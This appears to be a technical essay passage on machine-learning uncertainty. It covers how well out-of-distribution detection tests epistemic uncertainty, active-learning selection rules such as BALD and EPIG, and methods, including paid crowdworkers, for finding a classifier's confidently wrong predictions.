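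Some of the improvement comes from replacing mutual information. Wang and colleagues applied six measures to the same sets of predictions, so that only the formula differed. The average AUROC was 0.77 for mutual information and 0.83 for the generalised Hartley measure, which uses credal sets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar. The Hartley measure requires a calculation over every subset of the classes, which is feasible for ten classes (1,024 subsets) but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

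A new formula can make better use of differences between the candidate predictions, but it cannot restore differences that training has removed, as in Young's collapsed ensembles. These AUROC benchmarks would also not reveal an error of scale like the factor (α/τ)², because AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the inputs. An estimate a hundred times too large for every input has the same AUROC as the correct one.

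## Why detecting unfamiliar inputs is a different question

OOD detection is a fair test of an epistemic estimate only if unfamiliarity and ignorance of the label go together.

Suppose a fraction π of the images that a car meets come from some other distribution, in which an image x has probability q(x). The rest come from the training distribution, in which it has probability p(x). Bayes' rule gives the chance that a given image is OOD:

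P(OOD | x) = π · q(x) / [π · q(x) + (1 − π) · p(x)]

This formula does not include the label y, whereas epistemic uncertainty depends on how much the plausible models disagree about p(y | x). A van that went on sale last month may be OOD, yet every plausible model may correctly classify it as a vehicle. Conversely, the models may disagree about what a rare road sign means if it has only three training images, even though it comes from the training distribution.

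### The case for linking the two

The link is still intuitive. Hofman and colleagues, who built the probly software library, describe an input from a distribution the model was not trained on as the prototypical case of ignorance. The test is also convenient because researchers always know which dataset an image came from.

Benchmarks distinguish near-OOD images, which resemble the familiar images, from far-OOD images, which do not. In the probly tests on ImageNet, the near-OOD images came from two collections. One has 49,000 images of the classes most easily confused with ImageNet's own. The other has 5,879 images that its makers inspected one by one, because earlier test sets had turned out to contain ImageNet objects. The far-OOD images showed textures and plant and animal species. Hofman and colleagues ran similar tests on CIFAR-10, and the table gives some of their AUROCs.

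| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.917 | 0.951 |
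| Evidential network (EDL) | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |

The two credal methods, which are designed to represent ignorance about the model, did best, and this supports the link. But temperature scaling isn't designed to represent that ignorance. It divides a single network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities, yet it slightly outperformed the ensemble on the near-OOD ImageNet test, so a good score doesn't show that a method represents epistemic uncertainty. The comparison may put the ensemble at a disadvantage, because the ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights, which tends to reduce disagreement among them.

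Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, report higher scores on CIFAR-10 with a credal method called CreWare. A trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. CreWare compares a new image's features with those of every training image and gives each training image a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer the two are. The sum of the weights is the evidence, e. If all the evidence favours one class, the credal set includes every probability for that class down to

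α^(1/e)

where α is a chosen plausibility level, here 0.95. With evidence of 100, the probability of the class can be no lower than 0.9995. With evidence of 0.1 it can be as low as 0.60, and with 0.01 as low as 0.006. The set therefore widens when an image has few close neighbours in the training data.

CreWare's AUROC was 0.931 and 0.929 on two near-OOD datasets, compared with 0.918 and 0.912 for the best of six earlier credal methods. The scores were 0.980 and 0.972 on house numbers, and 0.941 and 0.920 on photographs of places.

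Scores from different papers are hard to compare. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the OOD data, mutual information had an average AUROC of 0.77 in Wang and colleagues' tests, described earlier, while *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) reported 0.872 for an ensemble's mutual information. Both figures differ from CreWare's 0.980 by more than any two methods differ in Löhr and colleagues' own test on house numbers, so training details and the choice of formula may matter as much as the method.

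### The argument against the link

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better methods of this kind will not solve the problem. Their argument has five steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier only for telling the known classes apart.
2. The classifier therefore need not learn the features that would distinguish a foreign object from those classes.
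3. Its output probabilities express doubt about which known class fits, and leave out doubt about whether any of them does.
4. Familiar inputs can cause a lot of doubt about the label, and foreign inputs very little.
5. A detector that relies on the classifier's features or probabilities will therefore make errors that no better scoring formula can remove.

To illustrate steps 1 and 2, Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached an accuracy of 95%. They then tried to detect dogs by Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far an image's features z are from the average features μ of the nearest class:

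min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how the features vary within classes, so a deviation counts for less in a direction where familiar images vary widely. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Fur is enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so the task hardly required the network to learn what separates cats from dogs, and the features it computed for the two animals overlapped almost completely.

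A network trained on only three classes provides limited evidence, but Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their OOD data came from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images that belong to none of those classes. To estimate the best that any detector could do with a network's features, they trained a linear classifier on examples of both the familiar and the OOD images. Even this "oracle", which had information no real detector would have, could not fully separate the two. With the largest network, which had been pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was still more than five points below a perfect score.

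Li and colleagues call this gap irreducible, which is slightly too strong. The oracle could draw only a flat boundary between the two groups, and a curved one might have separated them better.

Useful features can also be hard to identify. The Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average when the researchers used the OOD images to choose which directions in feature space to keep. But in one network, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and of plant and animal species. Someone who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect can't know which directions to keep.

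### Doubtful familiar images and confident mistakes

Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label may be correct. Using labels from human annotators, Li and colleagues found that networks are much more uncertain about these photographs than about other familiar ones. When they compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC fell to about 0.6. A detector that relies on label uncertainty will flag many of these photographs even though they come from the training distribution.

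The opposite error, being confident about an unfamiliar input, is more dangerous. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with high confidence. Its confidence was nearly the same for dogs as for real trucks, so no threshold could separate them. With networks trained on ImageNet, detectors similarly did no better than chance at telling pictures of stripes from familiar images.

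To measure how common such errors are, Li and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images, then measured the share of OOD images it also accepted. A detector that guessed at random would accept 95% of the OOD images. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, detectors based on the probability of the top label accepted 66.5% on average, and detectors based on three other scores computed from the networks' outputs also accepted over 60%.

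Suppose 100 of every 10,000 images on the road are OOD. At this threshold, a detector that misses 66.5% of them catches about 34 and also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar images, or 495. Only about one in 16 flagged images is therefore OOD.

Larger networks did better. With the top probability as the score, a small network missed 83% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, and the largest missed 56%. Li and colleagues read the remaining errors as evidence of a fundamental fault in the approach, though networks with richer features made fewer of them. Methods that combine features and probabilities did not reliably do better than methods that use only one of them.

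The researchers found the same pattern in text, using a version of the language model BART trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right 96.3% of the time on familiar sentence pairs from many genres. Its detectors missed 95–96% of the pairs from a collection based on image captions, which is no better than guessing. For pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles, the paper reports miss rates of 83–88% in a table but over 92% in the main text.

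### Training on foreign examples

If a classifier has no reason to learn about foreign objects, one remedy is to show it some. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the training loss:

average loss on familiar examples + α · average loss on outliers

The correct answer for outliers is an equal probability for every known class, and α sets the weight of this term. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in this way, with α = 0.5 and other photographs as outliers. Detection improved on most of the datasets with unseen classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outlier photographs.

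The method also made the network less accurate at classifying ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy fell by over 10% on images of the same classes that came from other collections or had simulated damage such as blur, fog and snow. Training on the outliers makes the network unsure about a wide range of images, which can easily include an unusual picture of a cat. For the car, such training might make it more cautious about snowploughs but worse at recognising cyclists in snow.

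One can instead add an "other" class, like the "void" class that Williams suggested. This corrects step 3, because the network no longer has to assign every input to a known class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but often failed with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. The method works if the foreign examples in training resemble those the network receives in use, and finding such examples is a form of the original problem of getting the right data.

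### Models of the inputs

A generative model can estimate p(x), the probability of an input, without labels. Aldomà and colleagues' domain uncertainty is a measure of this kind. It addresses the objection that label uncertainty is unrelated to where x came from, but p(x) alone is not enough. For a fixed π, the chance that an input is OOD depends on the ratio q(x) / p(x), and q(x) can't be estimated from the familiar data.

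Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs drawn from the normal distribution N(0, 1) and OOD inputs drawn from N(2, 1). The most accurate model of the familiar inputs is N(0, 1) itself. A detector that flags the inputs least probable under this model treats a familiar input at −2 as just as suspicious as an input at 2, and its AUROC is 0.855. A model with its mean far below zero fits the familiar inputs very badly, but it assigns lower probability to inputs further to the right. A detector using this model achieves an AUROC of 0.921, the best possible score here, though it would do badly if the OOD inputs lay on the left.

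Densities also depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose the brightness b of familiar images is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every brightness has a density of 1. If an engineer records b² instead, the density becomes 1 / (2b), which is 5 at b = 0.1 and about 0.56 at b = 0.9. Images at b = 0.9 now look one-ninth as probable as images at b = 0.1, though the images are the same. The ratio q(x) / p(x) stays the same because both densities change by the same factor.

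An accurate model also captures differences that do not matter for the task. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the familiar data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each breed of dog is 100 times rarer than each breed of cat. Every dog then looks less familiar than every cat, but this difference does not help detect horses.

Real models show similar problems. As the researchers deliberately made a model of ImageNet features less accurate, it became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. A diffusion model, the kind used to generate images, did fairly well at detecting plant and animal species but failed badly with textures. It had never trained on textures, but it could often restore a noisy picture of one accurately, so it did not assign them low probability.

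Some researchers use typicality instead of density. In a standard normal distribution with d dimensions, density is highest at the centre, but when d is large, nearly all samples lie about √d away from it. A point at the centre is therefore atypical in its distance from zero, but typical in the average of its coordinates, which is close to zero for nearly all samples too. Whether an input counts as typical therefore depends on which property researchers choose to measure.

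### Unlimited familiar data

Li and colleagues also argue directly against using epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs. They write that with unlimited familiar data, the posterior collapses onto a single model and epistemic uncertainty disappears. If low epistemic uncertainty meant that an input was familiar, no input would then be OOD, which is absurd.

This is correct when the familiar data determine the model's prediction for every input. In their experiment, a linear layer learned to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks from the fixed features of an ImageNet network. If familiar images vary in every direction of feature space, enough of them determine all the layer's weights, and so its prediction for any image, including a picture of a horse. All the plausible models then make the same wrong prediction for the horse.

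The claim fails when something matters only outside the support, like the hidden bit in Young's two-region example. So epistemic uncertainty doesn't always vanish, though Li and colleagues suggest it does. Their conclusion needs only one case in which it vanishes while the input remains unfamiliar, and the horse is such a case.

They further claim that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detection as familiar data accumulate. That does not follow just because it shrinks, since AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the inputs. Take a linear model with d features, each of which has a variance of 1 in training and is uncorrelated with the others, and labels with a noise variance of 1. After many examples n, the epistemic variance at distance r from the centre of the data is about

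r² / n

After 100 examples, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.01 at a distance of 1 and 1 at a distance of 10. After 10,000 examples, it is 0.0001 and 0.01. Both values have shrunk a hundredfold, but the distant input still has a hundred times the uncertainty of the near one, so a detector that used only epistemic uncertainty would rank the two inputs in the same order.

A detector that uses total uncertainty would do worse, however. If the noise variance varies between inputs, say from 0.5 to 1.5, an epistemic part of 0.01 hardly affects the total. Li and colleagues plotted the top probability of the averaged prediction, which combines both kinds of uncertainty. If they also used that probability as their detection score, this could explain why detection got worse with more data and approached the performance of a single network.

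### Researchers who keep using the link

Several later papers cite this critique or similar ones and still use OOD detection to evaluate epistemic estimates. Their claims are more modest than those Li and colleagues criticize.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty computed from the same predictions. Mutual information did best, with an AUROC of 0.860 for an ensemble separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. A measure based only on disagreement about the top label scored 0.762, since it is zero whenever all the networks choose the same class, however much their probabilities differ. But the researchers warn that such scores also depend on the kind of shift, so the result may not hold for other shifts.

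Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, likewise say that their scores are not universally reliable detectors. They ask which score works best when the predictions are held fixed. Theirs approximates mutual information as a sum over classes:

Σ Var(p_k) / (2 · mean p_k)

where p_k is the probability that a sampled model gives to class k. Dividing by the mean gives more weight to disagreement about rare classes, whose probabilities cannot vary much in absolute terms.

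In one test, a model learned to predict deaths among intensive-care patients from 44 measurements, and newborns were the OOD cases. The AUROC was 0.815 for the new score, 0.802 for mutual information and 0.688 for the probability of the top label. In another test, which used Japanese characters as OOD inputs for a clothing classifier, the AUROCs were 0.735, 0.724 and 0.665, in the same order. Epistemic uncertainty was a better sign of unfamiliarity than ordinary confidence in both tests, but it was still far from reliable.

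However, Aldomà and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which aleatoric estimates detected OOD inputs better than epistemic estimates did. They give these results and the critique by Li and colleagues as reasons to model the inputs separately.

Löhr and colleagues respond to the critique most directly. They write, "We do not claim to resolve this issue," but point out that CreWare compares each new input with the training data, whereas an ensemble only measures disagreement about the label. This answers step 3 of the argument well but does not answer step 2, because CreWare makes the comparison using features from a classifier that learned only the known classes. If dogs and cats have nearly the same features, a dog will have many close neighbours among the cats, and the credal set will stay narrow. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the features.

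### When the model is right about a shifted input

Suppose the car meets its first cyclist in snow and correctly labels it a cyclist. The image is OOD, so a perfect OOD detector would flag it. But if the plausible models all agree on the label for good reasons, epistemic uncertainty should be low, and the benchmark would count that low value as an error.

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 2% of familiar images and 5% of snowy ones. An ideal error detector would flag exactly the wrong answers. Used as an OOD detector, it would have an AUROC of only about 0.515, because it would treat most snowy images like familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector would have an AUROC of 1, but it would send every snowy image to a person, including the 95% that the classifier got right.

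The conflict disappears for unseen classes. A classifier without a label for snowploughs is wrong about every snowplough, so detecting a snowplough also means detecting an error. Most of the image benchmarks above use unseen classes, but in the tests on newborns and on sentence pairs from image captions, the model's labels still apply. A newborn still either lives or dies, and one caption can still follow from another. A detector that misses every caption pair does no harm if the model judges the pairs correctly.

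Engineers build image networks so that their predictions stay the same when an object moves across the picture, and often train them to ignore changes in lighting or sharpness. Li and colleagues point out that the better this works, the harder it is to detect such a shift from the predictions. They recommend deciding in advance whether the aim is to generalise to a shift or to detect it.

If uncertainty is meant to show when accuracy has fallen, researchers can test that directly. Löhr and colleagues trained a network on images of blood cells, then applied increasingly severe damage to the test images. Accuracy fell significantly, but the credal sets of the earlier methods barely grew. CreWare's grew much more, which is arguably better evidence of its usefulness than its AUROC, because the test relates uncertainty to the network's mistakes. But the test compares only averages at each level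 of damage, so it doesn't show that the sets were widest on the images the network got wrong.

### When nobody knows the training data

So far we have assumed that someone can describe the training distribution. But the developers of many large language models do not disclose their training data, so a hospital or school that uses one cannot tell whether a given question is unlike anything in that data.

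Li and colleagues came across a small version of this problem with images. They compared 54 networks, some of which had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD pictures were taken. Those networks were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD pictures than others with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, because the "OOD" pictures were not new to them. The researchers could explain the difference only because they knew what the pretraining data contained. If the data had been undisclosed, the difference might have looked like the result of a better detection method.

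Even when a language model's training data is fully disclosed, "OOD" can mean more than one thing. Li and colleagues counted the sentence pairs based on Wikipedia as OOD because they differ from the examples used to fine-tune BART. But BART had already been pretrained on a large body of other text, so an article unlike the fine-tuning examples may still resemble text from pretraining. A question can also be new only in its wording, if it asks about a well-known fact, or only in its content, if it uses familiar words to ask about something that happened last week.

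Epistemic uncertainty is hard to measure with a single fixed model. In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual Bayesian estimate is zero in this case, because there is no second model to disagree with the first. They explain that the zero means only that one model cannot express this uncertainty, not that it has none. Sampling several answers from the model does not solve the problem. Semantic entropy, which the probly library includes, groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. It measures total uncertainty, and it is zero when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

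Vashurin and colleagues compared four open models from different developers, and also compared models within sets that they had fine-tuned themselves. On two collections of text questions, the epistemic part detected wrong answers with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.68. The aleatoric part that remained after clarifying the question did better, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.81. Models from different developers may have been trained on many of the same web pages and so make the same mistakes. The researchers tested the epistemic part on OOD detection only with image classifiers, where they knew which inputs were OOD.

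Some inputs are certainly new, such as questions about events after a model's release. For other inputs, an organisation that doesn't know the training distribution can use one it knows instead, such as the questions it tested the model on before use. A detector would then flag questions unlike the tested ones. The model may have seen thousands of similar questions in training and answer them well, but the organisation has no evidence of that, so it has enough reason to check the answers.

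## Using uncertainty to choose which data to collect

An estimate of epistemic uncertainty that is too unreliable for a safety alarm may still help engineers choose which images to label next, because a bad choice only wastes a label. The usual procedure is active learning, which Dietterich (2024) describes in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*. Engineers begin with a trained model and a large pool of unlabelled inputs. A program finds the input with the highest epistemic uncertainty, a human expert labels it, and the engineers add it to the training data and retrain the model. They repeat this until they have spent their labelling budget.

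The standard rule for choosing the input is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, which Houlsby and colleagues introduced in 2011. It picks the input x whose label y should reveal the most about the model's parameters θ:

BALD(x) = H(y | x) − average over θ of H(y | x, θ)

This is the mutual-information measure by another name, so an image on which the two models in the earlier worked example disagree scores 0.531 bits, and an image for which all models give the same uncertain prediction scores zero.

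### Informative but irrelevant labels

BALD takes no account of which inputs the model will have to handle. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose replacing it with the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. This is how much the label of x should reveal about the label y\* of a random target input x\*, which comes from the distribution the model will meet in use:

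EPIG(x) = average over x\* of I(y ; y\* | x, x\*)

Suppose engineers preparing a car for Boston can label one of two images, a snowy street or a parade float. The labels depend on two unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first bit determines the label of snowy streets like this one, except in a random 10% of cases. The second bit always determines the label of the float. The engineers want to predict the label of another snowy street.

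| Image to label | BALD | EPIG |
|---|---|---|
| Parade float | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Snowy street | 0.531 bits | 0.320 bits |

BALD chooses the float, whose label removes one full bit of uncertainty but has no bearing on the target. EPIG chooses the street because two snowy labels agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other from 1 bit to 0.680 bits.

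Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that the gap between the two kinds of information can be arbitrarily large. In their example, a Gaussian process models a curve, and only inputs between 0 and 1 matter. Ten noisy labels, at the inputs 10, 20 and so on up to 100, provide about 5 bits of information about the whole curve, or half a bit each, but almost none about its values between 0 and 1. With more labels placed further away, the information about the whole curve grows without limit, while the information about the values between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

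The problem also arose when the pool and the test data came from the same distribution. In an artificial classification task with a pool of 100,000 inputs and a budget of 50 labels, BALD did much worse than random choice because it tended to pick inputs at the extremes. Larger pools contain more such inputs, and BALD's accuracy fell as the pool grew. EPIG did well on the same pool.

Another test came closer to distribution shift. The task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers, and the eight irrelevant digits received the label "neither". EPIG outperformed both BALD and random choice, and its lead over BALD was larger than in two tests where all ten digits mattered.

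EPIG requires examples of the target inputs but not their labels. This suits a planned move to Boston, because footage from there can serve as the target even if privacy rules prevent anyone from labelling it. EPIG still did well in experiments where no such examples were available and the targets came from the pool instead.

According to *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), David MacKay introduced the rule in 1992 under a different name, "mean marginal information gain". *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) uses a simpler form for Gaussian processes, where the uncertainty left after labelling an input does not depend on the label's value. Engineers can therefore calculate how much labelling each candidate would reduce uncertainty before anyone labels it.

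### The value of an observation

Young (2026) gives an exact formula for how much an observation Z reduces epistemic uncertainty about a target label Y\*, on average. With J again standing for the unknown fact about the world, the reduction is

I(J ; Z) − I(J ; Z | Y\*)

The first term is the information Z provides about J. The second, which Young calls the redundancy term, is the information Z would still provide about J to someone who already knew the target label. The parade float provides 1 bit about the unknowns and would provide the same bit to someone who knew the snowy label, so its value is 1 − 1 = 0. For the snowy street the value is 0.531 − 0.211 = 0.320 bits, the same as its EPIG. One of the rules in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* similarly subtracts from BALD whatever would remain unknown after someone had labelled a set of test inputs.

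The value can also be negative. In Young's example, J and Y\* are independent fair coin tosses, and a sensor reports their exclusive-or, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Before the reading, knowing J would not help predict Y\*, so their mutual information is zero. After the reading, knowing J would reveal Y\* exactly, so the mutual information, and with it the epistemic uncertainty, rises to 1 bit.

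However, the total uncertainty about Y\* is 1 bit both before and after the reading. The reading only moves that bit from the aleatoric part to the epistemic part, which is arguably progress because someone can now predict Y\* by finding out J.

Young measured a smaller increase in epistemic uncertainty after adding familiar data. Two candidate Gaussian processes were identical for inputs between −3 and 3, where all the training examples lay, but one varied more widely outside that range. Epistemic uncertainty about the label at 4 rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 training examples to 0.0145 with 32, averaged over many random training sets. With few examples, both models predict a value near zero at 4 and differ mainly in the spread of their predictions around it. With more examples, if the curve turns out to be high near 3, both predict a high value at 4, but one predicts a higher value than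 the other.

The increase is small compared with the maximum of 0.693 nats for two models. At an input of 8, where the familiar data have almost no influence, the uncertainty did not change measurably. With another pair of models, which were eventually distinguishable from the data, the uncertainty rose over about the first 12 examples and then fell. A team that looked only at those examples could wrongly conclude that more of the same data would never help.

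Young overstates the problem by describing data that raise the epistemic part as harmful for the target. An observation never increases total uncertainty on average, so if the epistemic part rises, the aleatoric part must fall by at least as much. Engineers who want accurate predictions should try to reduce the total, as EPIG is designed to do. If labels are related only through the model's parameters, as BALD and EPIG both assume, the aleatoric part doesn't change and Young's formula gives the same result as EPIG for that target.

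### Questions that models could not learn

A label can also be relevant but impossible for the model to learn from. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested BALD and several other selection rules on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. The tests covered five models and four datasets, with pools of up to 900,000 questions. None of the rules reliably did better than random choice, and some did worse.

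To find out why, the researchers recorded how confident a model was in the correct answer to each question during training. For 25–30% of the questions, its confidence stayed low throughout. Many of these required the model to read text ("What is the word on the wall?") or use outside knowledge. The selection rules picked such questions early and chose easier ones only as fewer hard ones remained.

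When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mainly these questions, the selection rules became up to two or three times as efficient with labels as random choice. Removing a quarter or a tenth of the pool helped less. A team choosing which data to label could not copy this remedy directly, because the researchers identified the questions by training on labels for the entire pool. Which questions are unlearnable also depends on the model, and one that can read text in pictures might learn much from the same labels.

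A good rule for choosing data also had little room to improve accuracy. On one dataset, a model that started with half of the labels improved its accuracy by only 2% after receiving the other half.

Selection by epistemic uncertainty worked better in the Risk Advisor experiment on heart patients, whose diagnoses were learnable. Dietterich wrote in 2024 that choosing by epistemic uncertainty alone was no longer the state of the art, and that newer methods also consider the pool as a whole, for example by dividing it into clusters and sampling from them. But covering the variety of the pool is not enough by itself. Karamcheti and colleagues included rules designed to do this, and these rules also picked the unlearnable questions.

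### Errors that a model makes confidently

All of these rules favour inputs the model is uncertain about, so they tend to miss its confident mistakes. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) imagine a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. It may learn to classify by colour and confidently label a white dog as a cat. Researchers call such errors unknown unknowns.

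BALD gives these images low scores even if the posterior is exact. Suppose a model that classifies by colour has a posterior probability of 99%, and a model that classifies by shape has 1%. For a picture of a white dog, the colour model assigns 99% to "cat" and the shape model assigns 99% to "dog". The BALD score is only 0.06 bits, compared with 0.92 bits if the two models were equally probable. Yet a label of "dog" would raise the probability of the shape model from 1% to 50%.

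The score is low because BALD averages over the possible labels using the model's own probabilities, which are very low for "dog". EPIG uses the same probabilities and has the same weakness. Random selection doesn't depend on them, so if 1% of the pool consists of white dogs, 300 randomly chosen examples have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Lakkaraju and colleagues write that active learning cannot find unknown unknowns, which is true of errors that all the candidate models share. But if one network in an ensemble is confidently wrong about an image and the others disagree with it, BALD will give that image a high score.

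According to *Illuminating Blind Spots*, small language models are especially prone to confident errors, and organisations often prefer these models for specialised work because they are cheap to run. Confident errors may therefore be more common where budgets are small.

### Searching the pool for confident errors

The simplest remedy is to audit a random sample of the model's answers, but this is an inefficient way to find rare errors. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost consider a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech, which make up less than 0.1% of the web. If the classifier correctly labels 95% of the pages in each class, an auditor must read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that the classifier labeled harmless.

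Lakkaraju and colleagues reduce this cost by assuming that confident errors occur in clumps. Their program first sorts the model's confident predictions into groups with similar features and similar confidence. It then chooses a group, asks a person to label a random member, and uses the answer to decide where to look next. In simplified form, each group's score is

(share of labels that revealed an error) + √(2 ln N / n)

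where N is the number of labels so far and n is the number from that group. The second term favours groups that the search has barely examined. Suppose ten labels from group A have revealed six errors and two labels from group B have revealed none. The scores are 1.30 for A and 1.58 for B, so the next label comes from B. If that label also reveals no error, A's score is 1.32 and B's is 1.31, and the search returns to A.

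In one test, the researchers trained an image classifier on black dogs and on cats of other colours, then searched the images it had labelled "cat" with confidence above 65%. The method outperformed choosing images at random, choosing those with the least confident predictions, and choosing those least like the training data. It used many of its labels on white chihuahuas and brown dogs and few on white cats, which the classifier had learned to recognise.

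Lakkaraju and colleagues say that the method can do no better than a blind search if errors are scattered at random, or if the recorded features do not distinguish errors from correct answers.

A search that rewards every error equally also tends to find the same error repeatedly. In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Bansal and Weld (2018) found that even the best policy of this kind returned near-duplicates, mostly striped tabby cats near a cage. They proposed rewarding a set of errors for how much of the test data resembles at least one of them, giving more weight to data the classifier is confident about. A search guided by this reward found more varied errors.

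Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, showed that the new reward was also flawed. The reward for finding an error could be large if the error lay near confident predictions, even if the classifier had been unsure about the error itself. On all four of Bansal and Weld's datasets, simply labelling the least confident predictions earned a higher reward than the search designed to maximise it.

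Maurer and Bennette also question the goal. A classifier that is 65% confident should be wrong 35% of the time, so finding errors at that rate reveals nothing new. Among 1,000 predictions made with 99% confidence, we should expect about ten errors, and only a much larger number would show overconfidence. They therefore assign each error a reward of log(1 / (1 − c)), where c is the classifier's confidence. The reward is 4.6 for an error at 99% confidence and 1.05 for one at 65%. They subtract a penalty if much of the data is far from every error found. In their tests, this search found overconfident errors more effectively than the earlier methods.

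### Paying people to beat the classifier

These programs can search only the pool that engineers give them, but people can look elsewhere. Attenberg and colleagues paid online workers to submit web pages that would fool a classifier. Workers earned up to 50 cents per page, and the payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

In the first design, workers had to wait for human judges before they knew whether they had succeeded, so the researchers added immediate feedback from the classifier. Workers then found it easier to submit harmless pages that the classifier flagged than hateful pages that it missed. The misses were the errors that mattered, so the researchers split the two kinds of error into separate tasks.

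They compared the final design with a standard audit, which sampled pages at random from each level of confidence.

| Classifier | Errors among workers' pages | Errors among audited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | Over 25% | 16% |

A quarter of the errors that workers found were pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence. Most of the errors from the audit were pages that it had only narrowly misclassified. The comparison measures how many pages the judges had to check for each error, but not how hard the workers searched. Workers could see the classifier's answer before submitting a page, so the percentages probably leave out many pages that they tried and abandoned.

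Later projects gave people more guidance. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, a program learns simple rules that approximate how the model makes its confident predictions, and workers then receive a rule to challenge. Android Police's *Machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021) describes an open contest in which Google invited people to search its Open Images collection, across 24 categories, for pictures that a model might confidently mislabel.

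Submissions from outside the pool widen the acquisition class, because workers can contribute kinds of pages that the engineers never collected.

It is less clear how much retraining on the discovered errors helps. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on the errors the workers had found and concluded that these errors belonged to coherent regions the original classifier had missed, rather than being isolated oddities. That is encouraging because a model can learn a pattern more easily than a list of exceptions. But they also warn that giving too much weight to a model's largest mistakes can be "catastrophic for learning", much as a few extreme points can pull a fitted line away from the rest.
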